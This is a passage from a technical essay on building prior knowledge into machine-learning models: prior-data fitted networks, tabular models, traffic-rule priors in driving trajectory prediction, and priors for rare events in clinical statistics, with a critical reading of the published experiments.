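The main advantage of using a prior is that it reduces computation. Training an ensemble of 20 penalised networks requires evaluating φ at every step of all 20 runs. Banana evaluates φ only while learning the prior, and sampling from the posterior then takes about as much computation as with a standard Gaussian prior. The saving matters when φ is slow to evaluate, as with the background score, where each training step has to differentiate a gradient. It is small for the drivable-surface rule, because a program can check the 415 candidate paths once per scene and store the results. People can also reuse and share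 a prior without having φ.

Driving researchers have mostly used penalties. Boulton and colleagues add their off-road loss, the cross-entropy over the rule's labels, to the ordinary loss:

$$L = L_O + \lambda L_K.$$

On Argoverse, this improved drivable-area compliance at every training set size tested. The gain was larger for paths to which the network assigned lower probability. Most of a network's off-road predictions are probably among these, so a metric based only on the top prediction may miss much of the benefit.

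*The Importance of Prior Knowledge in Precise Multimodal Prediction* (Casas, Gulino and colleagues, 2020) handles exceptions to traffic rules in a way that no prior can. Its program takes a graph of lanes and removes every connection that would require crossing a solid line or running a red light. Any lane a car can still reach is legal. At each moment, a predicted path earns a reward for being in a reachable lane and an equal penalty for being outside one, but only if the real driver was in a reachable lane at that moment. Otherwise the reward is zero, so training never penalizes the model for predicting a violation that happened. A prior can't make this exception because it is set before the observations.

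A path either obeys these rules or breaks them, so the reward has no useful slope for gradient descent. Casas and colleagues therefore use REINFORCE, an algorithm that draws paths from the model and makes each one more or less likely in proportion to its reward. Compared with an extended version of an earlier predictor, their model reduced the final lane error, the share of predictions that end in the wrong lane, from 10.1% to 6.3% for cars going straight, from 47.9% to 39.1% for left turns and from 39.6% to 28.1% for right turns. However, calculating the loss requires a record of what the driver did, so unlike Boulton and colleagues' pre-training, this method can't teach the rule from maps alone.

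### Training on simulated datasets

So far, every method has put the knowledge into the weights of the network that makes the predictions, or into the loss that trains it. Prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) put it into a simulator. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced them. The only requirement is a program that can generate datasets of the kind the modeller expects to meet. Training repeats four steps:

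1. Draw a task from the prior, for instance a random function that links inputs to outputs.
2. Generate a small dataset from that task.
3. Hide some of the outputs, and give the network everything else.
4. Adjust the network's weights to raise the probability it assigned to the hidden outputs.

After training the network on many simulated datasets, the modeller gives it a real one as input in the same way. The network then predicts the outputs for new cases immediately, without changing its weights.

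The speeding example shows why this produces Bayesian predictions. Suppose the simulator draws the share of drivers who speed on each imaginary road from Beta(1, 19), the prior of the expert who expected 5% to speed. It then generates eleven cars and hides the last from the network. Among the simulated roads where four of the first ten cars are speeding, the eleventh is speeding on 17%, which is the expert's posterior mean from Bayes' rule. The network minimises its negative log-likelihood by predicting this frequency, so it learns to answer 17% without computing a posterior.

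In general, the correct answer is the posterior predictive distribution, which averages the predictions of all tasks t, weighted by how probable the dataset D makes them:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,t)\,p(t\mid D)\,dt.$$

Müller and colleagues prove that the training loss equals the average KL divergence between the posterior predictive distribution and the network's prediction, plus a constant. A flexible enough, perfectly trained network would therefore match Bayesian prediction exactly.

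Müller and colleagues tested a PFN on Gaussian processes, for which the exact answer is known, and its predictions were almost identical to that answer. When the smoothness of the functions was itself uncertain, so that no exact formula exists, the PFN came closer to the correct prediction than the two standard approximations did. It was over 200 times faster than one and 1,000 to 8,000 times faster than the other. However, *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that the correct prediction gets harder to approximate as the inputs gain dimensions and the prior mixes more kinds of task.

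A PFN predicts outcomes, but its predictions don't normally show whether the uncertainty comes from noise or from too little data. Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato (2026) prove in *Decoupled PFNs* that even a perfect prediction can't separate the two. If a network predicts a car's speed to within 10 km/h, drivers on that road may vary by that much, or the network may have too little data about the road. More data would help only in the second case. The simulator sets the noise level of every task it generates, so they use those levels as extra labels and train the network to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, train transformers to produce samples from the posterior over a model's parameters. For common statistical models, the samples were similar in quality to those from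 standard methods.

### How expert knowledge gets into a simulator

*Position* (2025) argues for wider use of PFNs and points out that they allow detailed assumptions about a field that would be intractable in conventional Bayesian models. An expert writes these assumptions as a program. In *Prior-Fitted Functional Flow* (2026), the program consists of the equations that pharmacologists use to describe how a drug moves between parts of the body. The equations' parameters vary at random within a range that the researchers checked against values mined from the clinical literature. *PerturbPFN* (2026) simulates how cells respond to drugs, using random gene networks that are sparse, directed and divided into modules, as biologists believe real networks are.

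The strength of an assumption can also vary. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) concerns studies in which a hidden factor may influence both who receives a treatment and how they fare. Its simulator includes hidden influences up to a stated level, and the network is trained on many of these levels, so an analyst can choose after training how much hidden influence to allow for. Changing an assumption that was not varied in training means simulating new data and retraining the network.

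Some evidence suggests that the content of the simulation matters, not just its volume. *Leveraging Biokinetic Knowledge Priors for Data-Scarce Bioprocess Modeling* (2026) pre-trained an ordinary network on simulated growth curves before training it on scarce real data. The network is not a PFN, but the knowledge enters in the same way. The share of variance it explained rose from 17% to about 52%, close to the 55% explained by a network with the biology built into its architecture. The simulation had to include features such as a delay before growth and a limit to it, because smooth curves alone could not account for the gain.

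An expert has to specify more for a simulator than for a knowledge dataset. A program that labels paths by the speed limit needs only the limit, but to simulate traffic for a PFN, someone also has to specify how the share of speeders varies between roads and how far over the limit they go. Abdel-Azim and colleagues caution that hand-written simulations are typically oversimplified and are hard to specify when the data have many dimensions. If real data are unlike anything the simulator can produce, the proof no longer applies, because it covers only datasets that are possible under the prior. The network will still return a prediction, but with no guarantee that it is sensible.

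### Tabular models in 2025 and 2026

The most successful PFN is TabPFN, which predicts one column of a table from the others. Its prior is generic. According to *Learning Robot Behavior Priors from Non-Robotic Synthetic Data* (2026), its original simulator picks at random among cause-and-effect models, Bayesian neural networks and Gaussian processes. *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports that TabPFN was trained on about 130 million simulated datasets.

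The first version handled tables of up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns. In November 2025, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) raised the limits to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. The company reported that, with both methods on default settings, TabPFN-2.5 beat XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, on every classification dataset with up to 10,000 rows. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), released in September 2026, handles a million rows and 6,000 columns and has 220 million parameters. The company reports that a variant that uses extra computation for each prediction ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, a public benchmark. This variant won 96% of comparisons with the best method that is not a pre-trained tabular model, but only 57% with the best competing pre-trained tabular model.

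Carefully tuned ensembles of conventional networks still do best on very large tables and when predicting for a later period or a new group, such as a hospital, that the training data don't cover. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, though, TabPFN-3.5 matches them for later periods and new groups. Prior Labs had changed the simulator to generate more realistic grouped data, in which the test cases come from a different group than the training cases. This may well have helped, but the company also doubled the network's width and changed how it encodes each cell, and its report doesn't separate the effects.

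## What the driving experiments found

Schlauch and colleagues ran the two most direct tests of the method, in 2022 with the variational network and in 2024 with the SNGP. In both, they compared two similar networks, one that had first learned the drivable-surface rule and one trained only on observations.

Most of the results are given as average error or negative log-likelihood (NLL). The average error is the mean distance, over the six predicted seconds, between the driver's path and the network's most probable candidate. The NLL is the observation loss, measured on scenes kept out of training. A network that gave all 415 NuScenes candidates equal probability would have an NLL of 6.03. Each drop of 0.1 means that the correct candidate, the one nearest to the driver's path, typically gets about 10% more probability. The rule should improve the NLL more than the average error, because it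 doesn't predict which drivable path a driver will choose.

### How much of the gain came from the rule

For the 2022 study, Schlauch and colleagues trained each network separately on all 32,186 NuScenes training observations, on half of them and on a tenth, and averaged the results of three runs. With all the data, the average error was 4.77 m for the unmodified CoverNet and 3.99 m for the variational network with the prior. These two networks differ in more than the rule, so the study also included a variational network trained without the rule.

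Comparing against this third network separates the rule's contribution from the rest of the gain. With all the data, the error falls from 4.77 to 4.13 m without the rule and then to 3.99 m with it. With half the data, the figures are 5.47, 4.61 and 4.30 m, and with a tenth they are 6.37, 6.03 and 5.51 m. The rule's share of the improvement therefore grows as the data shrinks, from 18% with all the data to 26% with half and 60% with a tenth, as Bayes' rule predicts.

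With all the data, the rule's 14 cm improvement is less than twice its standard error, so three runs aren't enough to establish it. The NLL improved more clearly, falling from 3.14 to 2.98 with all the data and from 4.53 to 3.86 with a tenth of it. The rule also reduced the average error with larger and smaller sets of candidates, by 31 cm with 2,206 candidates and by 14 cm with 64.

The variational networks also used far more computation than CoverNet, so the other part of the gain is not due to variational training alone. CoverNet might have closed some of the gap with the same amount of computation.

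Schlauch and colleagues also tried adding the rule to the training loss as a penalty, as Boulton and colleagues had done. With the penalty, average error was higher than CoverNet's at all three data sizes. But the penalty's weight was 0.01, the lowest value in the range they searched, so a smaller weight might have worked better.

### The claim about half the data

The 2022 paper also claims that the method can compete with CoverNet using half as many observations. The evidence comes from a simplified network that trains with the prior but predicts in a single pass, using the mean of each weight. Trained on half the data, this network had an average error of 4.76 m, compared with 4.77 m for CoverNet trained on all of it. CoverNet's three runs had a standard deviation of 0.49 m, so the closeness of the match is partly luck. The simplified network also had a worse NLL, at 3.75 compared with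 CoverNet's 3.40.

A bigger problem is that the variational network without the rule already beat CoverNet with half the data, with an error of 4.61 m, so the result is little evidence of the rule's effect. Comparing the two variational networks is fairer. With half the data, the network with the rule had an error of 4.30 m, which is worse than the 4.13 m that the network without the rule reached with all the data. Interpolating between the two results for the network without the rule suggests that adding the rule helped about as much as increasing the data from 50% to about 80%.

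Schlauch and Klein go further in their summary and say that the variational network needs less than 50% of the data to perform competitively. This is correct compared with CoverNet, but again the rule provides only part of the advantage.

One figure in the 2022 paper also overstates the network's accuracy. The main results list an error of 1.63 m for the best of the five most probable candidates, using the network with the rule and half the data. The supplement lists 2.08 m for the best of five and 1.63 m for the best of ten.

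### More knowledge or more scenes

The 2022 knowledge task always used every training scene. Even with a tenth of the observations, the network with the rule therefore trained on pictures of all 32,186 traffic situations, while the network without it trained on about 3,200. Training on ten times as many pictures may teach a network to recognise road layouts, whatever the labels are.

This could also explain why the rule's share of the gain grew as the data shrank, because the informed network's surplus of pictures grew too. Schlauch and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by teaching the rule on the same tenth of the scenes, or by training another network on all the scenes with labels unrelated to driving. They report neither experiment. With all the data, both networks were trained on the same scenes, so the improvement in NLL from 3.14 to 2.98 is the clearest evidence in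 the study that the rule itself helps. Which explanation is right may not matter to a company that already owns the maps, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the method where extra inputs are scarce.

The training settings also make the results for small datasets harder to interpret. Schlauch and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size using all the data, then kept them for the smaller subsets. Settings that work well for 32,186 observations may work poorly for 3,219, and may hurt some networks more than others. The two variational networks shared settings, so comparing them with each other is safer than comparing either with CoverNet.

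### Smaller datasets and a second source of traffic

The 2024 study by Schlauch and colleagues used as little as 1% of the data and averaged results over five runs. It added Argoverse 2, which has 161,379 training observations from six American cities. The SNGP with the rule used the same settings as the one without it, and nobody tuned the strength of its prior, so the comparison probably didn't favour the rule. The paper doesn't specify whether the knowledge task used fewer scenes when there were fewer observations, but it refers to "subsets" only of the observational data, which suggests that the knowledge task again used every scene.

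The table combines results from both studies. Within each pair of columns, the only intended difference is the rule.

| Network and dataset | Training observations | Average error without rule (m) | With rule (m) | NLL without rule | With rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational, NuScenes (2022) | 32,186 | 4.13 | 3.99 | 3.14 | 2.98 |
| | 16,093 | 4.61 | 4.30 | 3.53 | 3.20 |
| | 3,219 | 6.03 | 5.51 | 4.53 | 3.86 |
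| SNGP, NuScenes (2024) | 32,186 | 4.53 | 4.45 | 3.23 | 3.19 |
| | 16,093 | 4.57 | 4.48 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| | 3,219 | 5.00 | 4.96 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| | 1,609 | 5.07 | 5.01 | 3.90 | 3.72 |
| | 322 | 6.33 | 5.39 | 5.48 | 4.40 |
| SNGP, Argoverse 2 (2024) | 161,379 | 3.60 | 3.51 | 2.74 | 2.69 |
| | 16,138 | 4.26 | 4.23 | 3.19 | 3.15 |
| | 1,614 | 5.02 | 5.00 | 3.96 | 3.75 |

On NuScenes, the rule lowered the SNGP's NLL by 0.04 with all the data and by 1.08 with 1% of it. With 1%, the correct candidate typically got about three times as much probability as it did without the rule. The gain on Argoverse 2 is much smaller at the same percentage, but 1% of Argoverse 2 is about as many observations as 5% of NuScenes. At that size, the rule lowered the NLL by 0.21 on Argoverse 2 and by 0.18 on NuScenes. With about 16,000 observations, it lowered the NLL by 0.04 and 0.05, respectively. The rule's benefit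 thus seems to depend on the number of observations in much the same way on both datasets, which is good evidence that the effect is real.

The rule hardly changed the average error, except with 322 observations from NuScenes, where it reduced the error by 94 cm. The reduction was 4 to 12 cm on NuScenes at every training set size down to 3% of the data, and 2 to 9 cm on Argoverse 2 at every size. Schlauch and colleagues drew each subset once and used it for all five runs, so the spread between runs doesn't show how much the 94 cm reduction depends on which 322 observations they drew.

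The rule also helped the SNGP much less than it had helped the variational network. With a tenth of NuScenes, it reduced the SNGP's average error by 4 cm in the 2024 study and the variational network's by 52 cm in the 2022 study. The SNGP may have had less room to improve, since its error without the rule was already 5.00 m. Its prior is also cruder. The absolute errors of the two studies are not strictly comparable, because the unmodified CoverNet, trained on a tenth of the data, scored 6.37 m in one and 5.89 m in the other.

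The 2024 study includes only the simplified, single-pass version of the variational network, so it doesn't show whether the SNGP predicts as well as the full version. With all the data, the full version's 2022 results are better on both measures. But the full version is much slower: in the published version of the 2024 paper, Schlauch and colleagues report that it takes 67 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 7 for the SNGP and 5.6 for CoverNet.

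### Pre-training keeps cars on the road but misplaces them

Schlauch and colleagues also pre-trained CoverNet on the rule and then trained it on observations with no penalty. This worked well when data were plentiful. With all of NuScenes, pre-training reduced CoverNet's average error from 4.92 to 4.60 m and its NLL from 3.47 to 3.21, nearly matching the SNGP with the prior. With 30% or more of the Argoverse 2 data, the pre-trained network had the lowest NLL of all the networks.

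With 3% of the NuScenes data, 97.8% of the pre-trained network's predicted paths stayed on the drivable surface, compared with 84.8% for CoverNet without the rule. But the pre-trained network's average error was higher, at 7.52 m compared with 6.23 m. The rule probably biases the network toward slow paths, which would explain both results, though the paper doesn't report predicted speeds.

Schlauch and colleagues write that pre-training on little data can be substantially worse than no pre-training on every measure except compliance. But in their results, pre-training also improved the correct candidate's average rank by probability, from 59th to 37th. The pre-trained network had learned to rank off-road candidates lower, but it chose badly among the rest.

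These results don't isolate the value of the penalty, because the pre-trained network is a CoverNet and the network with the penalty is an SNGP. With 3% of NuScenes, an SNGP trained without the rule had an average error of 5.56 m, almost 2 m lower than the pre-trained CoverNet's. Adding both the rule and the penalty reduced this only to 5.44 m. The study didn't pre-train an SNGP on the rule and then train it without the penalty, which would have been a direct test.

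### Whether the prior ever made predictions worse

The 2024 paper claims that the networks with an informative prior "never decrease performance". This is nearly true for the SNGP. The study compares the SNGP with and without the rule on seven measures, at seven data sizes and on two datasets. The version with the rule did worse in 7 of these 98 comparisons. Five of the seven concern accuracy, the share of cases in which the most probable candidate is correct. The largest drop in accuracy, from 13.4% to 12.6% with 3% of the NuScenes data, is too big to be rounding, but most of the others are tiny.

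The claim fails for the simplified variational network. Its NLL was worse than CoverNet's with all of NuScenes (3.60 against 3.47) and with a tenth of it (4.05 against 3.99). In the 2022 paper, Schlauch and colleagues attribute its poor calibration to discarding the standard deviations learned in training. The prior may therefore be harmless, but getting fast predictions from this method means accepting worse probabilities.

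### Moving to another city

A rule that holds in every city might help a network predict traffic in cities with no recorded data. Schlauch and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training on one city and testing on others. With NuScenes, they trained on Boston and tested on Singapore, and vice versa. With Argoverse 2, they trained on either Palo Alto or Miami and tested on the other five cities.

The results only weakly support the paper's conclusion that the rule makes the network more robust to such moves. For the SNGP trained in Boston, the rule reduced the average error in Singapore from 4.94 to 4.82 m. In the other three tests, it lowered the error by only 2 cm for the network trained in Singapore and raised it by 2 cm for those trained in Palo Alto and Miami. The NLL improved by 0.06 in the first test and by at most 0.02 in the others.

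A more robust network's NLL should also rise less when it is tested outside the city it was trained in. Without the rule, the Boston network's NLL was 3.32 in Boston and 3.58 in Singapore. With the rule, it was 3.26 and 3.52, so it improved in both cities but the gap stayed at 0.26. For the network trained in Singapore, the gap grew from 0.27 to 0.34, because the rule helped it in Singapore but not in Boston. The gap grew slightly for Palo Alto and shrank slightly for Miami.

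Schlauch and colleagues suggest that the rule may be less useful in Singapore, where every network's predictions left the road more often, and that the Miami network already had plenty of data. The rule is also limited because it doesn't cover which side of the road to use. Drivers keep left in Singapore and right in Boston, but a path in the wrong lane is still on the drivable surface. The paper doesn't specify whether the knowledge task included maps of the new city. If it didn't, adding them would be an easy improvement.

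### Adding rules about stopping

Both studies used a single rule. In April 2025, an overlapping team, Manas, Schlauch and colleagues, tried four in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*. They kept the drivable-surface rule and added three about stopping at red lights, at stop and give-way signs, and for pedestrians at crossings. Their network, SHIFT, extends the SNGP with an estimate of how inherently unpredictable each situation is.

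With all of NuScenes, SHIFT had an average error of 4.15 m with the four rules and 4.22 m without them, compared with 4.53 m for the SNGP without rules. The better treatment of uncertainty therefore accounted for 31 cm of the 38 cm improvement, and the rules for 7 cm. The rules also contributed the smaller part of the gain in 2022 when data were plentiful. Learning the rules one after another worked about as well as learning them together (4.11 and 4.15 m). Bayes' rule implies that the two methods would give the same result if the calculation were exact.

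Manas and colleagues also tested the rules separately. With only the stopping rules, the error was 4.10 m. With only the drivable-surface rule, it was 4.25 m, slightly worse than with no rules. They say the drivable-surface rule improves calibration because it lowers the NLL "from 3.19 (no rules) to 3.20", but that is an increase. The rule did improve the average rank of the correct candidate from 12.7 to 12.3. They reported no spread between runs and ran this comparison only with all the data, so it doesn't show whether the rule helps when data are scarce.

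Comparing the two papers gives a better idea of what more rules add, because Manas and colleagues also trained an ordinary SNGP with the larger set of rules, and their figures for the SNGP without rules match those from 2024. With all the data, the drivable-surface rule alone reduced the SNGP's average error by 8 cm, and the larger set reduced it by 22 cm. With a tenth of the data, the reductions were 4 and 31 cm. If the training was otherwise the same, most of the benefit came from the stopping rules. This is plausible because whether a car stops has a large effect on where it is six seconds later.

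The larger set also helped more in new cities, although the paper's labelling obscures this. Nearly all its figures for an SNGP "without rules" in the city tests are identical to the 2024 figures for the SNGP with the drivable-surface rule, so the label is probably wrong. Compared with the 2024 figures for the SNGP that actually had no rules, the larger set reduced the Boston network's average error in Singapore from 4.94 to 4.65 m and the Singapore network's in Boston from 5.38 to 5.17 m. The drivable-surface rule alone had reduced the Singapore network's error in Boston by 2 cm. Moving to the other city still increased the error by almost as much as before, by 26 cm instead of 32 for the Boston network and by 82 cm instead of 90 for the Singapore network.

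Manas and colleagues point out that a network can learn a rule only if its input shows what the rule depends on. They list stop lines, walkways and the paths of other road users as part of the input image, but not the colour of traffic lights. The red-light rule may therefore have taught the network mainly that cars often stop at stop lines.

All three studies also rely on CoverNet's fixed candidate paths. Schlauch and Klein mention a second predictor, MultiPath, but neither the 2022 preprint nor the 2024 paper has results for it. Many newer predictors output coordinates instead of choosing from a list, and Manas and colleagues leave open how to adapt the method to them.

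## Rare events and scarce data

In the driving experiments, the rule helped most when the training set was smallest. A large training set can also have too little data on rare events. A company with ten million recorded scenes may have only twenty in which a car approaches a level crossing whose lights are flashing, and the other scenes are of limited use for predicting what that car will do. How much a prior matters depends on the number of relevant observations, not the size of the whole dataset.

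### Ten thousand common scenes and twenty rare ones

Suppose an expert believes that drivers break some rule in 1% of scenes, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had watched 100 scenes. Her prior is Beta(1, 99), and she applies it separately to a common kind of scene and a rare one.

| | Common scenes | Rare scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes observed | 10,000 | 20 |
| Violations | 300 | 0 |
| Raw rate | 3% | 0% |
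| Estimate with the prior | 301/10,100 = 2.98% | 1/120 = 0.83% |
| Weight of the prior, k/(k + n) | 1% | 83% |

The expert was wrong by a factor of three in the common scenes, but the data almost completely correct her error there, while the estimate for the rare scenes still mostly reflects her opinion.

The raw rate of zero is no better, because twenty scenes without a violation are compatible with a wide range of rates. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no violation in n scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For twenty scenes the bound is 15%, or 13.9% if calculated exactly.

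With the prior, the corresponding bound is much tighter, at 2.5%. The twenty rare scenes contributed little to this, since the bound was already 3.0% before the expert saw them. If the true rate in the rare scenes is also 3%, there is still a 54% chance that twenty of them contain no violation, which would give the expert no sign that she is wrong.

She could use the common scenes to correct her prior for the rare ones. Starting from 3% instead of 1%, with the same confidence, she would get 3/120, or 2.5%. This is an improvement only if the two kinds of scene have enough in common, and twenty observations are too few to tell.

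Data can also be scarce when the scene is common but the event is rare. In the last layer of the network that Manas and colleagues use, each observation adds to the precision of a candidate path's weights in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives that path. This factor is 0.25 for a path with a probability of one half, but about 0.0002 for a path that drivers take once in 5,000 scenes. For the rarer path, 10,000 scenes therefore provide as much information about the log-odds as eight tosses of a fair coin. The number of violations in the data, here about two, limits the estimate.

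### Rare situations and rare violations

A prior that favours compliance has opposite effects depending on what is rare. At the level crossing, suppose that 1% of drivers cross while the lights flash. Twenty recordings will most likely contain no violation, giving a raw rate of 0%, but may contain one, giving 5%. With the Beta(1, 99) prior, the estimates are 0.83% and 1.7%, both much closer to the true rate. Here the situation is rare but the behaviour is normal, so a network that has learned from the rule that cars stop at such crossings can predict a stop even if its training data contains few examples.

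Suppose that at a junction with confusing signs, 10% of drivers enter a one-way street in the wrong direction. If two of twenty recorded drivers do so, the raw rate is correct, but the prior reduces the estimate to 3/120, or 2.5%. If none of the twenty do, which happens 12% of the time, the estimate is 0.83%, a twelfth of the true rate. At a steady 10%, it would take 80 recordings to raise the estimate to 5%. A car that relies on these estimates will leave too little room for oncoming traffic where such traffic is most likely.

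The model needs information about how often people break the law, and under what conditions. More knowledge of the law itself won't help here, since it forbids driving the wrong way at every junction. A road-safety engineer might know from police records that about one driver in ten goes the wrong way at this kind of junction. If she is as confident as the first expert, her prior is Beta(10, 90), and the estimates become 10% with two violations in twenty and 8.3% with none.

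Labels of 1 for legal paths and 0 for illegal ones cannot express this. The labelling program would have to give the wrong-way path a label of 0.1 at such junctions, because the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the label. Someone would also have to supply the failure rate and describe the junctions it applies to. As with the O-rings, there would be few observations to correct the rate if it were wrong.

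### How common scenes change predictions in rare ones

The calculations so far use a separate rate for each kind of scene. A network uses the same weights for all scenes, so training on common scenes also changes its predictions for rare ones.

A network with two weights is enough to show the effect. Let the score for a legal path be w in common scenes and w + v in rare scenes, so that w is shared and v matters only in rare scenes. The rule's labels fix both scores at 2, each with a precision of 100, so the knowledge task ends with w = 2 and v = 0. The second stage then has plenty of observations from common scenes, which favour a score of 1 with a precision of 10,000, and none from rare scenes. The exact Bayesian loss is

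$$L(w,v)=\tfrac{10{,}000}{2}(w-1)^2+\tfrac{100}{2}(w-2)^2+\tfrac{100}{2}(w+v-2)^2.$$

This is lowest at w = 1.01 and v = 0.99. The common score follows the data, while the rare score stays at 2. The weight v has changed to offset the change in w, although no observation involved v.

A diagonal approximation, such as the one in elastic weight consolidation, gives a different result because it replaces the last two terms with a separate penalty for each weight. With a precision of 200 on w and 100 on v, w ends at 1.02 and v stays at 0, so the score in rare scenes is also 1.02. The observations have almost erased the rule in rare scenes, although none of them came from those scenes.

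For the model to retain the rule in rare scenes, the knowledge dataset must include such scenes, the network must have weights that distinguish them from common ones, and the approximation must preserve the dependency between those weights and the shared ones. The diagonal methods don't preserve this dependency. SNGP and SHIFT preserve it only in their last layer, so training on common scenes can still change how earlier layers represent a rare one.

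Sharing weights sometimes helps. If drivers in common scenes break a rule three times as often as expected, they may well do the same in rare scenes. If they do, a network that carries this pattern over will predict better than a table. But data from common scenes can't show whether the pattern holds in rare ones.

### Leaning on rules in unfamiliar scenes

One way to protect the rule where data are scarce is to estimate, for each scene, how much relevant data there is. This is what RuleFuser does. It starts from the imaginary observations of each candidate path that Patrikar and colleagues derive from their ranked traffic rules. A learned planner, trained to imitate human drivers, then adds its own estimate of the evidence for each path:

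$$\beta_k = N_{\text{prior}}\,p_k + n_k.$$

Here p_k is the share that the rules give to path k, N_prior is the total number of imaginary observations, and n_k is the estimated number of relevant observations in the training data. The probability of path k is β_k divided by the sum of the β values for all paths. The rules therefore have a weight of N_prior/(N_prior + n), where n is the total evidence for the scene. A beta prior's weight has the same formula, except that n is a count rather than an estimate.

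The estimate comes from a normalizing flow, a network that represents a probability density. A density must integrate to one, so giving more evidence to scenes and paths like those in the training data leaves less for the rest. The planner can therefore learn to give unfamiliar scenes less evidence without seeing examples of them. When the planner was trained in Boston, its total evidence was 10.4 million in Boston and 3.5 million in Singapore. If N_prior were 3.5 million, the rules would have a weight of about 25% in Boston and 50% in Singapore.

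Patrikar and colleagues trained on recordings from one city in nuPlan, a public driving dataset, and tested on those from a second city. They compared RuleFuser with the learned planner alone and with a planner that only follows the rules. The safety score combines collisions and leaving the road, and lower is better. The average error is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over three seconds.

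| Test in an unfamiliar city | Planner | Average error (m) | Collisions (%) | Off the road (%) | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in Boston, tested in Singapore | Learned | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| | Rules only | 1.08 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| | RuleFuser | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Trained in Singapore, tested in Boston | Learned | 0.57 | 1.05 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| | Rules only | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
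| | RuleFuser | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.61 |

RuleFuser improved the safety score by 58% in Singapore and 19% in Boston, which Patrikar and colleagues average to 38%. In Singapore, the rule-based planner alone achieved nearly all of the gain. The Boston result is better evidence for combining the rule-based and learned planners, because they did about equally badly alone and the combination beat both. The rule-based planner had many collisions because it assumes other cars keep a constant speed, so it sometimes moved off too slowly to avoid being hit from behind.

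RuleFuser's paths were also less like a human driver's, with the average error rising by 26% in Singapore and 49% in Boston. The error also rose when the planner was tested in the city where it was trained. In Boston, it rose from 0.41 to 0.70 m, while the safety score improved only from 0.55 to 0.51. The rules evidently still strongly influence the paths in familiar scenes, perhaps because Patrikar and colleagues chose the N_prior that gave the best safety score on validation data from the training city.

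They also tried mixing the two planners in the same proportion in every scene. Across the home and unfamiliar cities together, RuleFuser was safer than this fixed mix for a given error, so estimating the evidence appears to help. The estimate separated the cities less well in the other direction. For the planner trained in Singapore, it was only about a fifth lower in Boston than at home.

Many scenes in an unfamiliar city are routine rather than rare events because, as Patrikar and colleagues point out, a car following its lane behaves much the same in both cities. When RuleFuser lacks data, it falls back on assuming that drivers obey the rules. That is reasonable for planning, since the car it steers should obey them, but Patrikar and colleagues also propose using RuleFuser to predict other road users. At an unfamiliar junction with confusing signs, the model would assign a lower probability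 to a wrong-way driver when it has the least evidence for doing so.

### Rare diseases and rare side effects

Medical statisticians have long worked on problems where they cannot get more data. The MYPAN trial, for example, compares cyclophosphamide with mycophenolate mofetil as treatments for children with polyarteritis nodosa, a rare inflammatory disease. *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion* describes how fifteen experts from across Europe met before the trial to agree on a prior. They put the most likely rates of remission within six months at 74% for cyclophosphamide and 71% for mycophenolate mofetil. The organisers also used unpublished data from a trial in a related disease.

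The planned trial would randomise 40 patients, 20 to each drug. With remission rates near 70%, the 95% interval for the difference between the drugs would extend about 28 percentage points either side of the estimate, so the trial alone couldn't distinguish the experts' two figures. Reliably detecting a difference of three points would take roughly 3,500 patients per drug. With a prior, doctors can record what they already believed and work out how far the results from 40 patients should change their minds, though it can't replace the larger trial. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* cites an earlier argument that recording beliefs before a trial also helps to judge whether its results would convince other doctors to change their practice.

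Rare side effects of common drugs pose a different problem, since there may be many patients but few events. Röver, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*, reanalyse 54 controlled trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, which researchers suspected of causing heart attacks. In 15 of the trials, no patient had a major cardiovascular event, and in another 21, events occurred in only one arm. None of these 36 trials provides a usable risk ratio by itself, because the ratio is zero, infinite or undefined.

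Prior information about the control group can help. The dataset also includes 64 studies of other diabetes drugs from the same period, whose control groups show how often such events occur without rosiglitazone. Suppose a trial records two events among 200 patients on the drug and none among 200 controls. If those studies support a prior control rate of 1%, with the weight of 1,000 patients, the estimated control rate becomes 10/1,200, or 0.83%. The ratio of the drug group's event rate to the control rate then falls from infinity to 1.2.

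A prior can also turn a reassuring result into a worrying one. The second dataset of Röver and colleagues covers nine trials of one cancer drug, with the figures altered to hide their source. In the two trials for one type of cancer, none of 435 patients on the drug had the side effect, compared with two of 415 controls. In the other seven trials, patients on the drug had it about 2.4 times as often as controls in the same trial. If an analyst uses these seven trials as the prior for the two, a simple calculation that ignores differences in follow-up gives a ratio of about 2.3 for the two trials, or 1.9 if she gives the seven only a quarter of their weight. She would conclude that the drug probably doubles the risk, although the two trials alone show no sign of harm.

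That conclusion is justified only if the drug has similar effects in patients with different cancers. Röver and colleagues extend an earlier model, which assumed one ratio for all trials, by letting the ratio vary between trials. This variation is hard to estimate. *Systematic review of methods used in meta-analyses* notes that tests for it have very low power when events are sparse. *Bayesian Approaches for Confirmatory Trials in Rare Diseases* reports that, with only two studies, the standard method gives intervals that miss the true value too often, and two common corrections give very wide intervals. Bayesian intervals with a prior covering plausible amounts of variation were generally an acceptable compromise.

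A prior for the variation between trials can come from published meta-analyses, but most of these concern common diseases. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in a sparse‐event meta‐analysis* warns that they may not represent the variation between trials of rare diseases. The prior can therefore have the same weakness as the data, because few of the many observations behind it are relevant to the case at hand.

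### Using invented violations to find real ones

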